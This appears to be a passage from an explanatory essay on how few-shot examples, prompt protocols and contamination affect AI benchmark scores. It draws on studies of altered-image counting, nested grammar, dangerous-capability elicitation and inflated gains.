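In terms of the weighted sum used earlier for ways of answering, the examples move weight from recalling the usual answer to looking.

Ordinary pictures left little room for improvement, since Qwen3-VL 32B already answered about 87% of them correctly without examples. Even so, correcting unreadable answers should have raised that score at least a little, because such answers should be about as common for both kinds of picture. Instead, the score fell slightly. The contrast is especially clear in the colour task, where with 16 examples the error rate fell from 30.0% to 3.3% on altered pictures but rose from 8.3% to 12.1% on ordinary ones.

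A misunderstanding of the question would be harder to rule out this way, because it might affect only answers about altered pictures. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about peacocks in general. If that were the main problem, a clear instruction should fix it, but when Vo and colleagues told models to answer only from what was visible, accuracy across their seven kinds of task rose by only 1.9 points. They did not test Qwen3-VL, which might respond differently.

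For the fourth step, the researchers made 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes. Counting this many shapes is difficult for models even when they have no prior expectation of the answer. Examples did not make counting reliable. Their effect varied with the number of shapes, and accuracy on pictures with 10 or 15 shapes fell below the zero-shot level. Examples also helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. These results fit the claim that examples can help a model use an ability that already works but can't easily improve a weak one.

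The simple control supports the conclusion more directly. Without any examples, Qwen3-VL 32B named the colours and shapes of plain objects perfectly and counted up to eight circles with 93.8% accuracy. It therefore had the basic skills before seeing a demonstration, though legs in a photograph are harder to count than circles.

The argument is strongest for colour and shape. For legs, it shows only a partial ability, since Qwen3-VL 32B scored just 35.8% on altered animals even with 16 examples. A model that always avoided the usual number of legs and guessed among the other four options would score 25%. Gemma-4 31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, which is too high to come from such guessing.

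The argument is weak for the direction task. Every altered picture shows an object facing up or down, while the ordinary ones show only the other four directions. With examples, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 21.0 points on the altered pictures and 21.5 on the simple control. The examples may therefore have clarified what "up" and "down" meant in this task, rather than overcome an expectation about how objects usually face.

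### Altered examples as a warning

Another explanation is that a model could have learned from the examples that altered pictures were common in this test, since about half of the examples showed them. The Princeton experiment does not isolate this effect.

Suppose the visual evidence in the peacock picture favours three legs over two by 100 to 1, but the model's prior probability that a peacock picture shows three legs is only 1 in 10,000. The odds are then about 100 to 1 in favour of two. If the examples raise that prior to 1 in 10, the odds become about 11 to 1 in favour of three. The visual evidence is the same in both cases, and "two" was a reasonable answer to the first prompt.

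This explanation also implies that the model already had the visual ability, but it differs on what the examples did and when the improvement should last. If the examples taught the model to look, similar examples without trick pictures should work too. If they instead warned it about trick pictures, it will probably go back to answering "two" when someone sends it a strange picture without a warning.

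Warnings can also change answers without making them correct. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini one ordinary and one altered example, told it the labels had been verified, and added a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. Answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. This is why Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, count errors that match the expected answer separately from other errors.

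GPT-4.1 improved much more with the same prompt, from 9.5% to 60.8%. But 68 of the 91 test animals were mammals, all with five legs, and the altered example also had five, so a warned model could answer "five" for every mammal without counting. The Princeton test makes this shortcut much less useful because its altered animals have anywhere from one to five legs.

If the examples made the models too ready to suspect a trick, accuracy on ordinary pictures should fall. The paper reports such losses in leg counting, of 7.0 and 6.3 points, but they are poor evidence for the warning explanation because they conflict with the overall results. For the 32B model, a loss of 7.0 points on 90 ordinary pictures and a gain of 32.6 on 110 altered ones would give an overall gain of 14.8 points, but the paper reports 20.7. Its separate figures for altered pictures imply that accuracy on ordinary ones rose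 from about 68% to 76%. The 235B model's overall gain of 18.1 points likewise requires a rise of about 4 points on ordinary pictures.

Even without this conflict, ordinary leg counting would be hard to interpret. A model that always gave the usual number should get all 90 ordinary pictures right, or 45% of the full set of 200. Yet seven of the ten models in the comparison of families scored exactly 30.0% without examples. Some of the "ordinary" pictures may show a number of legs the models did not expect.

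The researchers did not test sets with only ordinary examples, but they did try several other kinds before the leg-counting questions. Qwen3-VL 32B scored as follows with 16 examples:

| Examples before the leg-counting questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting legs, ordinary and altered animals | 54.4% |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming colours, ordinary and altered animals | 34.6% |
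| Counting legs, with blank pictures | 28.4% |

Examples of counting plain shapes gave about half the full gain, though they showed no altered animals. The colour examples did show altered animals, such as pink ravens, but added only 2.5 points. A general hint that the test contains trick pictures therefore seems to help little. Examples that paired blank pictures with unusual leg counts did not help at all, so this model evidently needed the example pictures, although models in several other studies made little use of them.

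Written warnings have also had a small effect. Alzahrani and colleagues used a prompt that warned that some images were digitally altered and instructed models to count only what was visible. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.8% on altered images and changed little on ordinary ones.

So a warning probably does not explain most of the improvement. It could still explain some of the 10.9-point difference between the shape-counting and leg-counting examples, since the five-legged dog is a warning specifically about legs. Practice on real animals could also explain that difference.

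### An experiment that would decide

The colour task is the best one for distinguishing the two explanations, because ordinary animals cover all six possible answers, from green frogs to pink flamingos. An evaluator can therefore balance the answers without using altered pictures. Leg counting does not allow this, because ordinary birds and mammals have only two or four legs.

The evaluator would put each of these prompts before the same questions about ordinary and recoloured animals:

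| Prompt | Warns of recoloured animals | Shows answers that require looking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary animals in six colours | No | No |
| Cars in six colours | No | Yes |
| Recoloured animals | Yes | Yes |
| No examples, but a statement that half the animals are recoloured | Yes | No |

Cars have no usual colour, so examples with cars show that the model has to look at the image, without hinting that colours may have been changed. If these examples raised accuracy on recoloured animals as much as the recoloured examples did, the model would not need a warning to improve. If the cars did little but the written statement worked as well as the recoloured examples, the warning would be the better explanation. Examples with ordinary animals alone could not distinguish between these explanations, because a model can give all of those answers from memory.

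The evaluator should also vary the number of recoloured animals among the 16 examples. If the examples act as a warning against the expected colour, the warning should grow stronger as the share of recoloured animals rises, and it should cause more mistakes on ordinary animals whose colour is hard to make out. Counting wrong answers that give the expected colour separately from other wrong answers would show whether the model was reading the picture or only avoiding the obvious answer.

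## How much help a test should give

The purpose of the score determines whether an evaluator may show a model a five-legged dog as a worked example before asking about the three-legged peacock. The example is fair help if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can count legs at all. It spoils the test if the evaluator wants to know what the model will tell someone who sends it one odd photograph, because that person won't include a worked example.

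People mostly use scores to support one of four claims: that a model does something in ordinary use, that it is better than another model, that it matches people, or that it can do something at its best. These claims require different prompts, and a score that supports one can be misleading about another.

### Ordinary use

If a test is meant to predict how well a model will do in ordinary use, its prompts should resemble the ones people write. OpenAI gave this reason for leaving examples out of most of the tests in *simple-evals*, a small library it released to show how it obtained its models' accuracy figures. The library emphasises zero-shot prompts that give plain instructions, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", and let the model write a chain of thought. OpenAI believes these prompts better reflect "realistic usage". It describes few-shot and role-playing prompts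 as carryovers from testing base models and models that followed instructions less well.

The library still uses three examples for DROP, the reading-comprehension test. Answers are scored by their overlap with a reference answer, so the examples probably remain to show how short an answer should be. If so, they make up for a weakness in the scorer. A person who asks how many touchdowns a team scored will accept a full sentence, so a scorer that accepted one would better predict that person's experience. A strict scorer is appropriate when software has to read the output, because an answer in the wrong form is useless to that user.

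Ordinary use also depends on the product. Someone typing a question into a chat window rarely adds solved problems. But a company that uses a model to sort customers' messages can write 20 labelled messages into its prompt once and reuse them for every customer. For that company, a 20-shot score on its own messages is the realistic one. A zero-shot benchmark prompt can also be unrealistic, since few users offer a model four lettered options. Prompts worded like real requests would give scores closer to the performance users see.

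Base models are a different case, because most people never use them directly. In 2026, DeepSeek still tested the base versions of its V4 models with examples in the prompt, as earlier developers had done. OpenAI stopped adding new models to its library in July 2025, so the library's table ends with models such as o3 and o4-mini.

### One model against another

The evaluation protocol can decide which model scores higher. *Gemini* (2023), a technical report, compared Gemini Ultra, Google's largest new model, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU. Gemini Ultra trailed by 83.7% to 86.4% when each model had five examples, but led by 90.0% to 87.3% under a procedure that used 32 chains of thought.

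The procedure works as follows. The model answers each question 32 times, with written reasoning. If enough of the answers agree, the scorer takes the majority answer. Otherwise it discards them all and takes the answer the model considers most likely without any reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a separate set of validation questions. An appendix to the report breaks the gain down:

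| Protocol on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples (GPT-4's score as OpenAI reported it) | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains, with the fallback to the most likely answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The fallback added five points for Gemini Ultra and almost nothing for GPT-4, which would otherwise have stayed ahead. Google applied the same procedure to both models, but it also designed the procedure and chose which result to emphasise. A developer can favour its own model by choosing among several protocols, just as it can by picking the best of ten sets of examples. But part of GPT-4's lead in the five-shot comparison may come from differences between the two companies' set-ups, since Google's run of GPT-4 without written reasoning scored 2.2 points below OpenAI's five-shot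 figure.

These results show that "better on MMLU" was an incomplete claim without the test protocol. They do not show how much the examples mattered, because the protocols also differ in how many answers the model gives and whether it reasons in writing.

Other comparisons in the report have similar problems. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, Google reported a lead of more than five points over the previous best model, GPT-4V. But Google compared a majority vote of 32 answers from Gemini Ultra (62.4%) with a single answer from GPT-4V (56.8%). With one answer each, Gemini Ultra led by 2.6 points. On GSM8K, Google wrote that the previous best score of 92% came from the same prompting technique as its own 94.4%. But its results table lists a vote over 32 answers for Gemini Ultra, and five worked examples plus supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.

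Mixed protocols can also spread when one table reuses scores from another. OpenAI lists Gemini Ultra beside its own models and marks Gemini's prompt as "unknown". The Gemini scores for MMLU, MATH and MGSM (a translated version of GSM8K) match those Google obtained with five, four and eight examples, respectively. OpenAI's own models were given no examples on these tests.

Even when every model gets the same prompt, that prompt can suit one model better than another. In the GSM8K experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral beat Llama by more than 16 points when the prompt contained only the question, but lost by almost 7 when it also included eight examples from the dataset. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would have reported a clear winner without seeing that the ranking depended on the prompt.

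A claim that one model is more capable therefore requires equal effort in prompting both models, as well as equal prompts. The evaluator can try the same list of prompts on both, choose each model's best prompt using one set of questions, and compare the models on another set. In Pushkin's study, Mathstral led by only 1.7 points when each model had its best prompt. That lead was measured on the same questions used to choose the prompts, so the true gap is uncertain, but it is probably much smaller than either single test suggested. A buyer who wants to know which model will work better with one particular prompt only needs to test that prompt.

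### People with training, models without

Comparing models with people is also difficult because human participants always get some help. They know they are in a study, receive instructions, and often practise first. A study of nested sentences shows how much this help can matter.

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. The inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and the outer verb, "are", with "keys". Many linguists regard the ability to nest clauses as central to human language. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models have this ability. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the next verb.

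English models such as GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when it came straight after its noun, as in "The keys that the man holds". When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets" separated the two, the models did worse than chance in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the other two nouns were plural. For instance, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to prefer "hold" to the correct "holds". Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models process grammar in a more brittle way than people do.

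The human results came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). In it, 61 Italian psychology students watched sentences appear one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed an error. Each student saw 540 sentences over two sessions. Both sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and the students learned after every sentence whether they had judged it correctly. Even so, they did only marginally better than chance on the inner verb in the hardest sentences (p = 0.028).

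The models had received no instructions, examples or feedback. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) gave models something closer to the students' practice. The main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. Before each test sentence, Lampinen placed two or eight complete, correct sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." The two-sentence prompts contained only the easy kind of nesting, with no phrase between the inner noun and its verb. The eight-sentence prompts had one or two sentences with such a phrase, but none from the hardest condition. No prompt shared nouns or verbs with the test.

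The table gives error rates on the inner verb. The last column comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the students' data and covers only the first time each student encountered an error of that kind after the practice block.

| Outer noun, inner noun, noun in between | No prompt | Two sentences | Eight sentences | Students, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular, plural | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 53.7% |
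| Singular, singular, plural | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| Plural, singular, singular | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 61.8% |
| All singular | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Average of the four conditions with a plural inner noun | 5.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 24.6% |

With two sentences in the prompt, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the students in every condition, even when Lampinen compared it with the students' results from the whole experiment. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters also beat them. The improvement can't come from using a newer model than Lakretz and colleagues did, because Chinchilla failed in the same way without a prompt.

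Without a prompt, Chinchilla chose the plural verb a quarter of the time even when all three nouns were singular. It evidently favoured plural verbs, so its errors do not look like a simple failure to follow the nesting. Lampinen suggests that such a fixed preference causes more errors when the model is less sure of the answer. Suppose the preference multiplies the odds of a plural verb by four. In an easy sentence, odds of 100 to 1 for the singular would fall to 25 to 1, but in a hard sentence, odds of 2 to 1 for the singular would become 2 to 1 for the plural.

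Results for the outer verb fit this explanation. In the hardest condition for the inner verb, the outer noun is plural, so a bias towards plurals helps with the outer verb. In that condition, adding eight sentences to the prompt raised Chinchilla's error rate on the outer verb from 3.7% to 21.3%. When the outer noun was singular and the other two nouns were plural, the eight sentences lowered the error rate from 76.4% to 8.8%. The prompt seems to have removed much of the bias, which had been hurting some answers and helping others.

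### Whether the prompt taught the test

A critic could say that Lampinen taught the model to pass the test. The critic would argue that a model that needs sample sentences has learned a pattern from the prompt, so its score is weak evidence of the grammar it knew before.

Several of Lampinen's other tests count against this. In one, the eight example sentences had no nesting, as in "The magician says that the journalist is nice", where each subject's verb comes before the next subject. Chinchilla's error rate in the hardest condition was still well below the students'. It fell further as nested sentences replaced these, but most of the improvement didn't depend on nesting. Lampinen concludes that the prompt mainly signals that careful, grammatical sentences will follow. A base model has no other reason to expect them, since its training text includes hurried forum posts and jokes.

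Lampinen also tested sentences harder than any in the prompt or the students' experiment. Some had an extra level of nesting, as in "The judges whom the teachers that the boy near the girls likes know are strict." This raised the model's error rate in the hardest condition from 15.8% to 38.7%, while adding two more plural phrases before the inner verb, without deeper nesting, raised it only to 19.5%. The 38.7% rate is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it is still lower than the students' error rate on the easier sentences. A model that had only copied the layout of the examples would have had little basis for handling an extra level.

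Lampinen wrote three prompts of each length, with singular and plural nouns roughly balanced, and the main result held for all of them, but the wording still mattered. Randomly mixing sentences from these prompts upset the balance and produced more errors, in the worst cases about as many as the students made. Telling the model that it was in a study and should use correct grammar barely helped. Presenting the test sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky helped considerably, though the model stayed below chance in the hardest condition. That prompt included no sample sentences, so the model already had at least part of the ability.

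The students also had practice, so if practice disqualifies the model's score, it should disqualify theirs as well. After 40 practice sentences, they missed 53.7% of errors the first time they saw the hardest kind of sentence. They seemed to improve with repetition, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and each student saw only five such sentences.

The comparison still has weaknesses. The students read Italian, while the models read English. The students had to notice an error as words flashed past, whereas the model only had to choose between two verb forms. A student who lost track of a long sentence and accepted it would miss every error in it, so 50% is not the chance rate for people, as it is for the model. With about 55 students, the 53.7% figure also has a standard error of almost 7 points. Lampinen's results remove the evidence that people could handle these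 sentences and models could not, but they are weaker evidence that models handle them better than people do.

### Equal help for people and models

A later study, Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025), used questions instead of verb forms. Hardt gave models sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy" and asked "Who hit who?" The table shows accuracy with no examples and with five.

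| Levels of nesting | GPT-4, none | GPT-4, five | Llama 3 70B, none | Llama 3 70B, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 100% | 64.0% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 90.0% | 53.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 84.5% | 45.5% | 9.5% |

Without examples, Llama looks better than GPT-4 at every depth beyond the first, but with five examples it looks far worse. Hardt's examples always had the same depth as the test sentence, so they could have taught the models a trick, such as naming the two people mentioned just before the first verb. To make that harder, Hardt asked about the next verb. GPT-4's accuracy at four levels was then zero without examples, 41.0% with five and 84.0% with 25. The objection about teaching the test is more serious here than for Lampinen's prompts, because the model was never tested on sentences deeper than its examples.

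Lampinen recommends giving a model examples whenever the human participants had examples or practice, leaving the hardest kind of item out of those examples, and checking several prompts. An instruction-tuned model may need only the written instructions that people received. Lampinen also insists on testing people on the same task. Someone who assumed that people understand nested sentences perfectly would take a 15.8% error rate as proof that a model cannot understand them, although the students made more errors.

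The same caution applies to exam scores. *Gemini* describes Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach the level of human experts on MMLU, which the benchmark's creators put at 89.8%. The model scored 90.0% using written reasoning and 32 sampled answers per question, but 83.7% with five-shot prompting, so only the first score passes that mark. Written reasoning is fair help because a person sitting an exam can also reason on paper, but a person can't take the exam 32 times and submit the majority answer.

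### Best performance and dangerous abilities

A model's best performance is the highest score that any reasonable prompt would produce. Each prompt an evaluator tries gives a lower limit on that score. If a model solves 70% of problems with a prompt that doesn't give away the answers, it can solve at least about 70%. If it solves 20%, it may still do much better with another prompt.

This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. A developer that wants to release a model needs to know that the model can't do such things, and a low score with one prompt doesn't establish that. Suppose Hardt's questions were a dangerous task and the developer's rules required extra safeguards at 50% accuracy. At four levels of nesting, GPT-4 scores 19.5% without examples, so it would not get the safeguards, even though a user who pasted in five solved problems would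 get 84.5%.

The evaluator has to test both with and without examples, because always adding them would make Llama look much less capable than it is and often lowers the scores of reasoning models too. If one reasonable prompt in five brings out an ability, a single randomly chosen prompt will miss it 80% of the time, but ten independent prompts will all miss it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The real risk is higher, since prompts written by one team tend to resemble each other. Reporting the best result can overstate the score by a few points, but in this setting that usually does less harm than missing the ability.

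Evaluators of dangerous abilities have made this approach explicit. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities to avoid underestimating what they can do.

METR (2024), an American organisation that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, published more detailed guidelines. It wants a score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Thieves or employees could modify a model, and so could anyone if the developer publishes its weights. Even if nobody can modify it, thousands of users may try prompts the evaluators never thought of.

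METR's evaluators first improve the set-up on a group of development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | METR's examples | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| "Spurious" | The model ignores a simple format, or lacks a general fact such as today's date | Fix the problem and continue or rerun, or count the run as a success |
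| "Real" | The model misunderstands a technical concept, or lacks a hint specific to one task | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
| "Tradeoff" | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or fix it only on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain |

These rules can help an evaluator decide which demonstrations to add, although METR did not write them for that purpose. An example that shows the model where to put its answer fixes a spurious failure, and the same example would work for almost any task. Worked steps that help on long problems but distract the model on short ones involve a tradeoff. An example that contains the key idea for one test problem would hide a real failure. The Komi-Yazva sentences that a program matched to each test sentence come close to doing this, because they supplied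 words the model probably did not know.

The rule about hints is debatable when the task is dangerous. A beginner may have no solved example of a similar problem, but an expert might have dozens and could paste them into the prompt. A test without such examples can show that the model is of little use to the beginner, but it doesn't measure how useful the model would be to the expert. Evaluators could report a separate score for each kind of user, giving the model the help that user could supply.

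Too much help is also a problem, because it can make a harmless model look dangerous and lead a developer to restrict it needlessly. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that its method may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. METR also calls its recommendations "reasoned guesses", since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

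The guidelines require evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this afterwards by asking another team to try. If that team raises the score from 20% to 80% by adding five ordinary solved problems to the prompt, the original evaluators had not found the model's limit.

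## Ways examples inflate a score and how to detect them

When adding five solved problems to a prompt raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, the lower score may understate the model's ability, or the higher one may overstate it. A score is inflated if part of the rise does not support the claim an evaluator bases on the score, so whether a gain counts as inflation depends on the claim as well as the prompt.

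Some gains are not inflation. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5's early scores were too low because the scorer could not find most of its answers, and Llama's gain from worked examples was probably elicitation. On the fruit-map puzzles, by contrast, ruling out the fruits that cannot be the answer can add about 27 points. That gain is inflation if the evaluator claims that the model mapped the grid.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measure inflation as the score with a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. A single gain can combine inflation with the other effects. Here is an invented example:

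| Prompt | Score | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 50% | – |
| Full format instructions, no examples | 58% | 8 points: the bare score was too low |
| Examples with the shortcut removed | 62% | 4 points: elicitation or learning |
| Original examples | 70% | 8 points: inflation |

A shortcut inflates a score only if the model uses it. In one programming task that Shao and colleagues examined, the model could have read the expected results from a file, but it wrote a working program without opening the file. Its score was therefore valid, although the test still needed repair.

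### Shortcuts in the examples

A program that generates test questions often generates the examples too, so both share the same patterns. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which a model had to work out from data which variables influence which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects. A solution that relied on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, on a scale from 0 to 1, without solving the hard part. That solution did not come from examples in the prompt, but a few examples would make such a pattern easy to notice. Shuffling the variables removes the pattern.

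A model can also answer correctly by copying labels from the examples, as when a retrieval program fills the prompt with labeled bank messages that resemble the test message. An evaluator can measure how well copying works without running a model, by giving each test message the label of the most similar example. If that rule scores 85%, a model that scores 88% has shown little understanding of the messages. The 88% may still be a good forecast of the model's accuracy for a bank that plans to use the same retrieval program.

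Examples can also reveal how common each label is. Suppose 80% of the reviews in a test are positive and a model scores 75% with no examples. Five randomly drawn examples will contain four positive reviews on average. If the model then labels every review positive, it will score 80%, even though its answers no longer depend on what the reviews say. Evaluators can remove this cue by using equal numbers of examples for each label, and they can detect the problem by comparing the model's score with the share of the most common label.

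Picking the best of many example sets adds a few more points to the score. Telling a model when its answer is wrong, as EYE-Q does, also gives it information from the answer key.

### Questions and tasks seen in training

Contamination means that a model's training text contained material from the test. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a report of 1% to 45% contamination across widely used benchmarks.

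Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the model has seen the test questions and their answers during training. In task contamination, it has seen other solved examples of the same task. A model trained on thousands of labelled reviews may really be able to classify reviews, so task contamination need not inflate the claim that it has this ability, but it does inflate the claim that the model can pick up a new task from an instruction or five examples.

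Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. For each model, they compared datasets released before its developers collected the training data with datasets released afterwards. They counted how often the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common label.

Models were significantly more likely to beat this baseline on the older datasets, both with and without examples. On newer datasets that showed no sign of contamination, only an early GPT-3 model beat it by a statistically significant margin, on one sentiment dataset.

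Newer datasets might be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult, such as GSM8K, and measured how well smaller models did after fine-tuning on each remaining dataset. Those scores had no relation to the release year (R² = 0.001). But a dataset can be easy to learn from thousands of labels and still be hard to understand from a prompt, especially if its labels follow specialist conventions. One of the newer datasets, for example, contains financial text. There were also only three or four newer datasets for each of the most recent models, too few for a precise comparison.

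The researchers also searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA. They could count matching examples for 24 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with LLaMA, accuracy rose by an average of 7.5 points in the six combinations with at least one match and fell by an average of 2.3 points in the other 18. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples that matched RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy on that test rose by 10.6 points. Factors other than contamination also affected accuracy, since the largest gain, 24.2 points, came on a dataset with no matches.

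Another of Li and Flanigan's tests is weaker because a capable model can pass it by inventing examples. They asked models to write training examples for each task and counted any suitable example as a sign of contamination, even if it matched nothing in the dataset. One GPT-3.5 model with training data up to June 2021 produced examples for a dataset released in 2023. Li and Flanigan point out that data can leak before release if a dataset's creators try it on a commercial model, but it is at least as plausible that the model invented the examples.

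The study shows why a gap between scores on old and new datasets needs an explanation before anyone credits a high score to learning from the prompt. The models it tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so it does not show that current models fail on new tasks.

### Examples that affect recall

Contamination can inflate the gain from examples if the examples help a model recall test items it saw in training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 the beginning of items from four public datasets and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly or almost exactly. Depending on the dataset, it did so for 11% to 16.5% of items with no examples, 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 examples, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. In nearly all conditions, GPT-4 also did better at the actual tasks on the items it could reproduce.

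Some of this apparent recall may be pattern-following. One item from WNLI, the dataset with the 75% rate, begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and continues with "Pete is very successful". A model that has seen how other WNLI items replace a pronoun with a name can work out this continuation without having memorised it. On RTE, the rate never rose above 24%.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use examples to detect contamination. Their method, CoDeC, has three steps:

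1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a dataset item on its own.
2. Put another item from the same dataset before it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for many items, and report the percentage for which the probability fell.

Adding another item from the same dataset to the prompt usually helps a model predict the text if the dataset is unfamiliar, but it helps little and can disrupt recall if the model has memorised the dataset. In tests on 13 models with known training data, datasets from the training data had higher contamination scores than unseen ones in 99.9% of comparisons. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers also advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

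Examples seemed to strengthen recall in Golchin and colleagues' study but weakened it in Zawalski and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two tested recall differently. Golchin and colleagues asked a chat model to write a continuation, and their examples showed what kind of continuation they wanted. Zawalski and colleagues only measured probabilities, so their test did not require the models to follow a request.

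CoDeC needs token probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold. Its score can also rise when a model has trained on text closely related to the test, not only on the test itself. When Zawalski and colleagues applied it to more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks, though a few scored notably higher. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the method to check its datasets before crediting gains to a new way of reasoning.

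### The argument about emergent abilities

Researchers have called an ability "emergent" when large models show it, much smaller ones do not, and nobody trained the models specifically for the task. Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, argue that many such results have a simpler explanation. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who also worked on that paper, restate and extend the argument:

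1. Base models generally fail at complex tasks when the prompt has no examples.
2. Large enough base models can do many of these tasks with examples.
3. Instruction tuning lets a model do from an instruction what a base model does from examples.
4. So a tuned model that succeeds without examples may be drawing on the same in-context learning and training data, with no new kind of reasoning.

If this is right, the scores correctly show that the models can do the tasks, and are inflated only when used as evidence that a new kind of ability appears as models grow.

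The argument would be much weaker if tuned models could do tasks that their base versions could not do even with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for such cases on six tasks, three of which earlier researchers had called emergent, and found none. But they tested only versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and six tasks are a small sample.

The argument's first step is also less true of newer models. Yandex's developers found two recent base models that did well on hard mathematics and programming problems without examples. Many current models also get further training in reasoning, which the study did not test. In the TwinICL shape puzzles, GPT-5.4 learned far more from the same examples once the researchers turned on its reasoning and told it to look for a rule. In-context learning may have contributed, but it does not explain why reasoning made so much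 difference.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also conclude that fears of an existential threat from AI are overstated. Their evidence does not support this, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability.

### A gain of 235% from three examples

*When Does Multimodal AI Help?* (Li, 2026) reports an unusually large effect from worked examples. Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, used coloured maps of radio interference between satellites and ground stations to answer questions about causes and remedies. In one table, three examples raise its score from 0.172 to 0.576, an increase of 235%. In another, they raise it only from 0.207 to 0.209.

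According to a note in the paper, the tables should not be compared. The large gain was measured on the full test set with the standard prompt and a keyword-based score, while the tiny gain was measured on a subset of reasoning questions with modified prompts and a score based on all words. The scoring rules probably do not explain the whole difference, because both scores increase when an answer shares words with a reference answer. A third measure, based on shared words in the same order, also rose in the first table, from 0.192 to 0.576. The questions and prompts must matter too, but the paper gives too little detail to separate their effects.

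Li's method casts doubt on the large gain because a program wrote the reference answers by filling in templates, and the examples came from the same benchmark. Suppose a reference answer is "Five satellite beams and three ground stations share the C band, which causes interference." A model that copies the sentence pattern from the examples but gets both numbers wrong still matches 12 of the 14 words, for a word-overlap score of 0.86.

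The model also had little chance of reading the right numbers from the maps. The reference answers contain band names and transmitter counts, but each map adds up the interference from all shared frequency bands, so it does not show how many transmitters use a particular band.

Li's other tests support the same conclusion. Covering the parts of the map that received the most attention changed the model's text in 18% of cases, compared with 17% for random parts. When the model had to name the quarter of the map with the most interference, three examples lowered its accuracy from 23.5% to 21.0%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

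The examples probably taught the model mainly the vocabulary and sentence patterns of the reference answers, although Li concludes that they activated a latent ability to reason about radio interference. If the score is meant to measure reasoning about the maps, most of the 235% gain is therefore probably inflation. The near-zero gain in the other table does not prove that the model cannot reason about the maps, because word overlap is a poor measure of that ability in both tables.

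### Controls and what they rule out

Five controls can test other explanations for a gain:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, but full format instructions | The examples only clarified the task and answer format | The examples still score higher |
| Examples of a different task in the same layout | Any solved examples would have helped | Only the right examples raise the score |
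| Unrelated text of equal length | A longer prompt was enough | The unrelated text does not raise the score |
| Questions beyond the examples' range | The model copied a pattern that works only within that range | The gain persists |
| Fresh questions | The examples helped the model recall old questions | The gain is about as large on the fresh questions |

For the interference maps, the most useful control would be a prompt that states the answer template and vocabulary but contains no examples. If that prompt scored about 0.576, the examples would have added little beyond the template and vocabulary. The evaluator should also score the numbers and band names separately from the rest of the sentence.

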